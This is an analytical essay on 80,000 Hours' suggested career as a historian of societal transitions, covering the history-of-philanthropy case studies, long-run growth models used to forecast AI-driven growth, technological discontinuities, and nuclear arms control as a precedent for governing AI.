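# 80,000 Hours' suggestion to become a historian of large societal transitions

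## What 80,000 Hours suggests and why

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and advises people who want to do good with theirs. It began in Oxford in 2011, and its name refers to the length of a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its publications include reviews of how much good a person could do in different careers. One review suggests becoming a historian of large societal changes. This historian would study long-run economic, intellectual or moral progress; the history of social movements, philanthropy or wellbeing; and inflection points, which are periods, such as the Industrial Revolution, when a long-run trend changes direction or speed.

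The suggestion grew out of longtermism. In *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defines it as the view that changing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". A stronger version replaces "a" with "the". The reasoning is that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what people do now may predictably affect how their lives go. 80,000 Hours (2026) still counts the prospects of future generations among its foundational concerns. Anyone who hopes to influence the long-term future has reason to study how history has gone so far and what has changed its course.

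### The review and where it came from

80,000 Hours recommends this path only mildly, so it would be unfair to judge the suggestion as one of its top recommendations. The current review, *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse*, is short. 80,000 Hours labels it "Sometimes recommended — highly competitive" and says it is based on a "shallow investigation". In September 2025, the index of reviews placed the path below the eleven top-ranked careers and the second tier, in an alphabetical list at the bottom with a warning that some of the advice there was a little out of date.

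The suggestion began with a quick poll in 2020, when Arden Koehler and colleagues at 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which careers they thought people undervalued. If two advisers named the same career, the team counted that as a presumption in its favour. The team then spent a little time on each idea. Koehler published the results on June 26 in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (Koehler, 2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. The historian path came first on the list.

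Readers' comments improved the entry. One commenter under Koehler's Forum post pointed out that an economist could do much of the same research with better fallback options, and that anthropologists had written two of the works cited as examples of history. Koehler revised the text in response. Another commenter, the researcher Michael Aird, supplied a list of topics. Koehler asked Aird to write it up separately, then linked to the result. The revised entry reappeared that August in 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), and the standalone career review followed in October 2021, according to the dates in 80,000 Hours' topic archive.

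The text has changed little since then. 80,000 Hours has added a passage on research outside universities and dropped one institute from its examples, but whole sentences of the argument date from summer 2020.

### The argument in four premises

80,000 Hours does not set the argument out formally. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The past shows what range of changes is possible in the future.
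2. Existing scholarship rarely draws lessons for action from that past.
3. Skilled people could fill the gap.
4. Decision makers would use the results.

80,000 Hours has become slightly more ambitious about the first of these. Its 2020 text said this work could help us understand what might cause future shifts. The current text adds that history may shed light on which changes are "possible (or probable)". Probability is much harder to establish. A single example can show that a change is possible, but estimating its odds requires a number of comparable cases, and there has been only one Industrial Revolution.

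80,000 Hours bases its claim that skilled people could fill the gap on an impression that there "seem to be" openings for historians, anthropologists and economic historians, especially in quantitative work or work focused on impact. It never states outright that decision makers would use the findings, but the case for a high-impact career depends on this. A history of industrialization can be excellent without changing anyone's plans, but it would not then do the kind of good that 80,000 Hours is recommending.

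The argument doesn't mention AI, which is odd in a review from an organization that now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI. The subject comes up in the recommended interviews, which include Allan Dafoe on whether anyone can stop or shape a technology, Ian Morris on whether deep history suggests a coming intelligence explosion, and Michael Webb on AI and jobs, alongside episodes on the abolition of slavery and the history of the idea of extinction. 80,000 Hours' coverage has since shifted towards AI, which is the subject of four of the five podcast episodes it has filed under this topic since the start of 2025. Readers who share the organization's current priorities have to infer for themselves that earlier economic and technological upheavals are the closest precedent anyone has for what AI may do.

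### The evidence from the history of philanthropy

Of the four premises, 80,000 Hours offers evidence beyond an impression only for the claim that scholarship rarely yields lessons for action. Its evidence is that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it could not find enough literature that met its needs. Coefficient Giving is also the biggest donor to 80,000 Hours, so it is not an independent source, though what it did is well documented.

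The project started at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving later split off. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wanted to know what philanthropy had achieved before advising anyone on how to do it. In *Philanthropy’s Success Stories* (Karnofsky, 2012), he reported finding very little material of interest, with the main exception being a casebook by Joel Fleishman and colleagues. The next year GiveWell staff talked to about fifteen journalists, academics and think-tank people, who broadly agreed that there wasn't much material. According to the plan, which Open Philanthropy later republished, a useful case study would explain what role philanthropy had played in a change, what else had contributed, who had opposed it and what good it did. GiveWell set a rough spending limit of $250,000 for 2013 and hired Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy with a doctorate from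 Columbia.

Soskis (2013), in *GiveWell Project Review*, first checked whether the gap was real. He listed hundreds of works, consulted dozens of the most promising, and found that only a small handful dealt fully with impact. He defined impact as whether a program met its own aim, how much good it ultimately did, and whether a government or another institution successfully took it over. Historians seldom asked whether the same result would have happened without the funder.

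He gives four explanations for this finding. Many of the best books cover decades, so they give any one program only a few pages. Historians can trace the effects of early twentieth-century foundations because government was small and there were few other funders, but as both grew, it became harder to tell what caused what. Archives for recent decades often restrict access. It is also very hard to follow an idea from a foundation's grantee into law.

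In *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project*, Soskis explains that in each case study he tried to answer questions the books had not: what would have happened without the philanthropist, and how much credit one actor deserved relative to wider political and economic forces. The first case study covered a program in which two foundations spent $25 million over four years on health care for homeless people, through 19 local coalitions. Congress adopted the model in a 1987 law. Soskis judged the foundations' influence undeniable, but found that it depended on homeless advocates, whose separate campaign had created the political opening. In *The First Case Study from Our History of Philanthropy Project*, Hassenfeld (2014) noted that a shorter account had made the foundations look more important. GiveWell had repeatedly heard the program described as one of philanthropy's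 clearest successes, so in this case a trained historian did change a funder's view.

A later study, of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, was less conclusive. Nearly everyone Soskis interviewed was fairly sure that philanthropy had mattered, but almost nobody could say which grant had. Soskis saw this as a paradox, because more people work on more important laws, which makes it harder to credit any one of them. The same problem makes it hard to draw lessons from changes far larger than a health care law.

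Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine commissioned case studies by Soskis and three other authors, on subjects including drug safety, marriage equality and nuclear nonproliferation. It also lists several literature reviews and three studies from the Urban Institute, a think tank where Soskis continued the work. The cost was modest. *Showing grants tagged "History of Philanthropy"*, from the foundation Good Ventures, lists five grants between 2013 and 2017 totaling $462,833, including $365,833 to the Urban Institute. That total excludes consulting fees, which the funder does not record as grants.

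GiveWell's *Urban Institute — History of Philanthropy Case Studies* (2024) is a better guide to the price of one study. GiveWell first paid $50,000 for two studies, and by June 2026 it had raised the budget to $180,000 for seven or more, or about $25,000 each. By October 2026 the Urban Institute had published one of the first two. GiveWell said the main risk was that the work "might lack focus on actionable questions", which is the same fault 80,000 Hours finds in academic history. The arrangement also shows that a funder with a question can hire an established historian for a single study, even if nobody has planned a career around such work.

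Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* gives three examples of what the funder learned from this work. Its staff became more willing to take on daunting problems over long periods. They learned that funders had often led the creation of successful nonprofits, though they had expected funders mostly to back other people's plans. They also came to believe that helping a young field grow can lead to policy change even when no political opportunity is in sight. *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) summarizes an in-house study of eight fields. In two of them, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility plausibly stunted both fields.

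These lessons are usable, but they are the funder's own account of what it learned, and it names no grant that it made or refused because of them. The lesson about greater ambition is the most doubtful, because staff deliberately chose cases that looked like strong successes. The 2013 plan had also suggested a list of twenty major failures, and without those nobody can tell how often a long and daunting project succeeds.

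### Does the gap extend to industrialization and collapse?

Even if the gap in the history of philanthropy was as wide as Soskis found, the history of economic growth or of failed states need not have the same gap, and the five works that 80,000 Hours cites suggest that it doesn't. Only Fleishman's casebook is about philanthropy. The others are David Landes on why some nations grew rich and others stayed poor, Jared Diamond on the fates of human societies, Joseph Henrich on culture and human evolution, and David Christian on history at the largest scale. Scholars have not neglected these questions, and economic historians have argued over the causes of industrialization for generations, often with numbers.

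Several of the reasons Soskis gave are also specific to his field. For example, closed foundation archives don't hinder research on eighteenth-century wages. He also suspected that the causal accounts he wanted might be in histories of movements and institutions rather than histories of philanthropy. He had started with books written from a funder's point of view, the literature he knew best, so part of the gap may reflect where he looked first.

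There may still be a narrower shortage of people who apply this large and contested literature to specific decisions. Landes, for example, wrote to explain wealth and poverty, so a grantmaker deciding what to fund next year has to work out the implications alone. Applying the research is worthwhile, but it requires fewer people than a neglected field would, and perhaps people with different skills.

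### What the work would look like

The topic list from the Forum discussion gives a better sense of the job than the review does. Aird (2020) listed ten topics in *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, but warned that the author had no background in academic history and had been doing this sort of research for about six months. One topic is the history of societal collapse and recovery. If societies usually recover, a disaster that kills many people is less likely to ruin the long-term future, and a longtermist funder might put more of its money into preventing outright extinction. Another is how often past long-range predictions, including predictions of doom, came true, which bears on how far to trust today's. A third is how long Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union could have lasted in more favourable conditions, which bears on how much effort to put into preventing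 a lasting dictatorship. Aird guessed that historians had studied what might have kept such regimes going but had neglected how long they could have lasted.

80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* lists five questions under history as examples, without ranking them. The most uncomfortable is how many historical successes, if any, came from people explicitly trying to address challenges 30 or more years away. A funder choosing between a distant problem and a present one needs to know this, and an answer of "almost none" would be a practical problem for longtermists. Another question is how often technologies have caused sudden jumps in progress, which would help a government decide whether to prepare now or expect some warning. Others concern the causes of arms races, which negotiators want to prevent, and past successes and failures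 in regulating technology. On regulation, 80,000 Hours points to research Katja Grace did outside academic history on the Asilomar Conference, where biologists debated limits on their own genetic experiments, and on Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep early findings on nuclear fission secret.

Aird had noticed a pattern in such research. People in effective altruism with no historical training would write a fairly brief analysis, others would find it very interesting and possibly base big decisions on it, and nobody would follow it up in depth. If that is right, some decision makers already rely on brief historical analyses, which is the best reason so far to think that better work would find readers. But Aird also knew of an exception at AI Impacts, a small research group, where people without a background in history had studied sudden technological jumps with what looked like real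 rigour, and perhaps more usefully for decisions than most academic historians would have. Aird was not sure whether that counted for or against becoming a historian.

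## Using the history of economic growth to forecast the effects of AI

Research on long-run economic growth is a good test of Aird's observation that people may base big decisions on brief historical analyses. Forecasters at Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it ever has. Part of their case that it could was that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, and the evidence for that depends on rough estimates of the size of ancient populations.

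### From ancient populations to a formula

The economist Michael Kremer published the classic version of the idea in 1993. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that Kremer used estimates of world population going back a million years and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. The proposed reason is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Ideas can drive this loop because, unlike a plough, the same idea can be used by everyone at once.

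David Roodman of Open Philanthropy applied the idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Without its random shocks and a tiny allowance for depreciation, the model of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, comes down to

*g = s·y^B*

where *y* is GWP, *g* is its annual growth rate and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference, and the economy grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate forever. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. Kremer's estimates for population were close to that, at 1.03 and 1.22. Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of about 1.46.

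Suppose growth is now 3% a year and nothing random happens. The formula then gives these waiting times, in years:

| *B* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Output becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 | never |
| 0.55 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 61 |
| 1 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 33 |

The last column is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling takes only about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 61 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, and it happens for any *B* above 0.

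### Why the model's date is 2047

The median date in Roodman's fitted model is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, whereas counting 61 years from 2019, the last year in the data, gives 2080. The dates differ because the starting growth rates differ. In the model, expected growth depends only on the current size of the economy, not on recent growth. The 2019 level of GWP and the fitted values of *s* and *B* give growth of about 7% a year, while actual growth was about 3%. Starting from 7%, output becomes infinite after about 26 years, and the random shocks account for the small remaining difference.

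Roodman's median date of 2047 assumes that growth will more than double at once, and treats the slow growth of recent decades as chance. His own tests count against this, because they show growth since 1960 falling further and further short of what the model implies. The date also depends on the choice of data. Including every year since 1950, instead of one year in ten, moves the median to 2073, and fitting the model to population instead of gross world product moves it to 2175.

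Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. A well-known earlier projection shows the danger of taking such a date too literally. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and projected an infinite number of people on Friday, November 13, 2026, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, treats the infinity in Roodman's projection as a sign that the formula stops being accurate before that point. New ideas take time to spread, for example, and the economy needs energy, which is limited. When Roodman added natural resources to a related model, the takeoff used them up and output crashed.

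Roodman concludes from the result that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. If the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly because of AI, though a collapse is possible too. He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. If people reinvest at the same rate, they now add four units of each input instead of one, for a total of six, and output rises to 36. Textbook models produce steady growth instead because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how much a society can spend on research.

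### How forecasters used it

Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson drew heavily on economic theory in a 2021 report on whether AI could drive explosive growth, meaning growth of roughly 30% a year. As Karnofsky summarizes the report, most growth models imply explosive growth if machines can do all the work of research and production. Growth would start to accelerate before full automation if automation went faster than in the past.

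Karnofsky used both pieces of work in a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He argued that AI able to do science could restart an old feedback loop, in which better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer societies began having fewer children, but an economy that can build its own researchers doesn't need a high birth rate. Karnofsky used long-run history to suggest that such a loop had operated before, and to answer readers who thought 150 years of steady growth made any forecast of explosive growth absurd.

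### What the ancient figures are worth

The main historical challenge came from Ben Garfinkel, who studied premodern growth as a hobby project that Garfinkel said "got out of hand". In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) checked the sources of the numbers. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not used, and most of them did not clearly show growth speeding up in the way Kremer described. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of accelerating growth.

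The economic historian Timothy Guinnane was later just as harsh about another standard source, the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, from which Roodman took population figures up to 1400. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), Guinnane showed that many of the atlas's numbers are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from what they believed about its economy. The figures are therefore a poor basis for testing any theory of how population and the economy affect each other, because they already reflect McEvedy and Jones's own theory.

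Errors in early population estimates can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. Roodman's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500. These figures imply growth of about 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.064% a year afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true number in AD 1 was 50% higher, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. One database that Roodman used to weight the observations gives a margin of error of 75% for that date.

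Roodman checked whether errors in the data would change the forecast. Raising or lowering all the figures by their margins of error moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But because this check shifts all the old figures in the same direction, it doesn't cover the case where a single important figure is wrong, or where the people who compiled the figures had a particular story about growth in mind.

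### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

The main alternative to a gradual speed-up in growth is that growth jumped. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in 2000, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which treats history as a series of growth modes, each with its own fairly constant growth rate. Growth was very slow before farming, faster after it, and much faster in the industrial era. Hanson's forecast was more extreme than Roodman's. If the next transition resembles earlier ones, the world economy could enter a new mode within a century and double every two weeks or less.

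The record contains only two well-known transitions, to farming and to industry. Even if both were real jumps, they are too few to show when a third will come or how large it will be.

In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, but thought that dropping them removed only one piece of support for continuous acceleration. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and a single constant rate for the whole industrial era fits that period badly. Christiano also pointed out that the case for separate growth modes relies heavily on the traditional idea of distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions, which anyone who distrusts old guesses about population should also be wary of.

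Another commenter found the jumps more believable because there were concrete stories about what had caused them. Christiano answered that with enough such stories, the change starts to look continuous again. Historians could help with this kind of dispute, since it depends on what caused growth to change and when, as well as on which curve fits best.

Roodman also replied, objecting that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1. He argued that what matters is whether *B* is above 0, because any positive value eventually leads to an explosion. He's right about the mathematics, but a positive estimate can't settle the argument because a one-off jump in growth would also produce one. The formula will give a *B* above 0 for any economy that was small and slow-growing for millennia and then became large and fast-growing.

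A better test is whether the model's errors look random. Roodman ran this test, and they don't. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the values since 1990 were all low. If industrialization was a break with the past, one would expect this pattern of a burst of growth followed by steadier growth. Roodman wrote that growth may well be best seen as episodic, though he noted that Hanson's version of that view also leads to an explosion.

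### How much the answer matters for AI

Karnofsky thought that whether past growth accelerated matters a little to the argument for explosive growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he guessed that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably well, but he was far from confident. If better data ruled that out, he expected a corrected extrapolation to still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, and he cited Hanson's paper as an example. He thought the theoretical case for an explosion would be unaffected, though the overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

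This is a fair description of how the argument works, but it is awkward for anyone hoping historical research will change forecasts. If gradual acceleration and sudden jumps both support roughly the same conclusion, finding out which one happened won't change many plans. Karnofsky also conceded that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, so the replacement forecast is weak evidence and the argument rests mostly on theory.

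Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) go further in that direction, using a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Using such a model requires an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, but not of the population in 5000 BC. If research becomes difficult fast enough, the feedback dies out. Researchers estimate this rate from records of research spending and technical progress, few of which go back before the twentieth century. These records are still historical evidence, and much better than estimates of ancient population, but analysing them is mostly a job for economists. A rate measured on human researchers also may not hold when machines do the research.

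The last 150 years also provide the best historical argument against a rapid explosion in growth, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Since 1870, average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year. During that time, Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these transformed the whole economy, and some also made research more productive, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. A typical desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the productivity of the people using them has grown far less.

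Jones attributes this to "weak links". Producing something usually requires many tasks, so the ones that machines can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper, reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations: if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for about half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19%.

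These inventions may be the reason growth didn't slow down, a possibility Jones himself raises, so the steady 2% doesn't show that they did little. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give some support for this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calculated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved at their actual rates. Essentially all the growth in productivity up to 2023, beyond what came from adding labour and capital, would have disappeared. On this account, the economy needed constant new automation just to keep growing at its usual pace.

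Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. The technologies on his list automated some tasks and left the rest to people, and in his model the large gains come only when machines can do nearly everything. History is therefore a better guide to the period of partial automation than to what follows it. When Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to past data and ran it forward, growth took off, but with a delay of about 75 years, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026).

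For someone deciding how to prepare for AI, the difference between that delay and Roodman's 2047 matters much more than whether growth accelerated between the Bronze Age and the Middle Ages.

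## Using past technologies and shifts in power to guide AI strategy

Forecasts of economic growth can draw on thousands of years of rough figures, but most other questions about AI strategy have no comparable data. A government may want to know whether to prepare for a sudden leap in AI capabilities, whether to guard its lead in research or get more businesses using the technology, or whether a rival would ever agree to shared control. To get advice from history, a researcher looks for similar past cases, works out what determined their outcomes, and argues that the same cause is at work now. The last step is usually the weakest, because the claim about AI can still be a guess even when the evidence about the past is excellent.

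### How often technology leaps

AI Impacts, the small research group whose rigour had impressed Aird, wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve in a sudden jump on its way to human-level ability. A jump could give whoever made it great power before anyone else could respond, while steady progress would leave more time to notice problems.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the old trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since it took five years, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and those over 100 years large. It also calls a jump "robust" if the earlier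 trend was so clear that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and the public, offering $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They ended up with 38 trends and found ten events that had each caused a large, robust jump in at least one of them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall, when the previous height record had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. The others are the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, intercontinental missiles, nuclear weapons, a superconductor discovered in 1987, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World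 War, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it.

Grace's explanations are more useful than the count. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. If AI works the same way, steady gains on tests could produce a sudden change in how people use it once it is reliable enough to do a whole job alone.

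Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharply changed pace at some point, and that in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If it holds up, a government that sees one jump in AI should expect more fast progress to follow.

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. The researchers treat this figure as an upper limit on the rate for technology in general, because they had picked trends they thought likely to jump. Even so, Grace found jumps "more common than I thought".

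*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, chooses its cases another way, starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve seemed to have had big jumps. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, which the post rounds up to about 10%. This sample is fairer, but the judgments are rougher because they mostly came from reading the Wikipedia article on each technology. The post then raises the estimate to 30% for AI. This figure matters most for AI strategy but relies least on history, and the post describes the adjustment as unprincipled.

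AI Impacts had made the same step more carefully before it finished the survey. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the view that large jumps are very rare, then considers reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that whoever builds an advanced AI system can then cheaply make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Another is the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, but AI Impacts answers that such loops are common and very rarely run away. The group found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open.

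The answer about copying is strong, but the one about feedback is weaker because it depends on the choice of reference class. A reference class is the past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new one to estimate its odds. Ships and bridges can't do research on themselves, so a long record of them is weak evidence about a technology that might be able to.

The results also depend heavily on what is measured and which trend is fitted. In energy released per unit of weight, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, but AI Impacts could not show that they were any cheaper for the same explosive power. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size is assumed to grow linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits the kind of hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to the world economy. A commenter on another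 LessWrong post, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, complained about people who choose the period and the metric "to fit a narrative".

A jump is also not the same thing as an important change. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris gun were both jumps, but the ship lost money for years and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin was important but caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. The only other AI trend in the survey, the strength of chess programs up to 2018, was smoother still.

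One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* thought this made the distinction almost useless, since by the same standards the Industrial Revolution would count as continuous. The reader suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Another reader calculated that a secret AI project costing $1 trillion, at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, would put its owner less than four years ahead of trend, because the computing power used in AI was growing so fast. By AI Impacts' definition that isn't even a moderate discontinuity, but a rival government would still be worried by a project that cost 10,000 times as much as any other known one.

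### Inventing a technology or spreading it

AI could also change the balance of power between countries without a sudden jump. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how earlier technologies did this. He wants to know whether the United States should focus on keeping its breakthroughs from China or on getting AI into use throughout its own economy.

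Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, changes industries across most of the economy. Many scholars have instead assumed that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, which they call a leading sector. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews his evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many engineers with good connections to scientists and entrepreneurs, and it mechanized one industry after another. In the second, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, although Germany made the celebrated discoveries in chemistry. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but Japan never caught up with the United States, where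 businesses of all kinds adopted computers.

Britain also led the world in cotton textiles, so its rise fits either theory. Japan is the better test because the two theories predict different outcomes there. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States. There are only a handful of industrial revolutions to study, so one such case is more useful than several that fit both theories. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen praise Ding for including a case in which the expected change of leader didn't happen.

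Ding traces the difference to training. Countries that spread a technology widely had ways to teach ordinary engineers to use it, from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees. He thinks the United States has the same advantage over China in AI. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, he therefore advises the country to focus on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to advanced technology. That means creating more places that train AI engineers and helping smaller firms that want to use AI. He has since added that shutting out Chinese students would be self-destructive, because many of them join America's pool of AI engineers.

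Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his research was about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. So an official who wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons could accept everything in the book and still favour restrictions.

David Kang, another of the reviewers, doubts that computers explain what happened to Japan, because its population was far smaller than America's and its governments put off economic reforms for decades. Ding replied that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, closer than China's today, at about 65%. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that the slow spread of computers held it back more than its population or its politics did. One case can't separate these causes.

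Daniel Drezner objected that the theory only works in hindsight. Officials would have to know in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and then wait decades for the benefits. Ding answered that researchers have had some success spotting such technologies early, by counting how many kinds of patent use a new technology's vocabulary. He also argued that scholars can usefully tell leaders what not to do.

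Wei and Solingen briefly raise a more serious problem, asking whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's explanation depends on countries needing many trained engineers. If AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to put AI to work, a country with few engineers could catch up quickly, and America's colleges would be less of an advantage. Ding did not address this in his reply.

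Victor Seow of Harvard, the historian among the reviewers, welcomed the attention to how people use technology, which historians have long urged on a public that thinks mostly about inventions. He wanted to know more about how governments decide that a technology has spread. He wrote that systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy up close and prone to overstatement. This matters when comparing American and Chinese use of AI, because the number of firms that report using it is weak evidence of what they do with it.

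### The failed plan to control nuclear technology

Great powers might agree to control a technology together if competing over it is dangerous. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the most serious attempt so far. In March 1946, a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would hand them over at the end of a gradual process.

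Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made it tougher. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its nuclear resources before the United States gave up much. The Soviet government instead proposed a ban under which countries would destroy all their bombs within three months. By the end of the year, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The plan failed in December because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained from the vote.

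Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack. Many American officials also saw no hurry because they expected the US monopoly to last for years. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Better diplomacy alone would therefore probably not have prevented the failure.

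That makes it hard to say what a negotiator on AI should do differently, and Zaidi and Dafoe don't give specific instructions. Their first lesson is that governments can adopt a proposal that would normally look naive if a technology is frightening enough. Some supporters won't expect the proposal to succeed, and support can vanish quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against expecting governments to follow a clear strategy. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch then made the veto his main issue, although critics pointed out at the time that it hardly mattered, since no veto would stop countries from going to war over a broken agreement.

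Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make it harder to control. Private companies develop it, more people can get hold of it, and outsiders would find it harder to check what a country is doing. A country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. A few other differences make control easier. In 2021, they thought the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests.

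They also acknowledge that they have a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore pay less attention to the outcome than to what happened along the way, such as how leaders reacted to new information and formed their beliefs. They want to widen the range of political possibilities that people consider, without claiming to predict which will happen. This is the best defence of drawing on a single case, and the wider range should include bad possibilities too. In the late 1940s several American generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for threatening it with war. Anyone planning for a race in AI should consider that people may make similar proposals.

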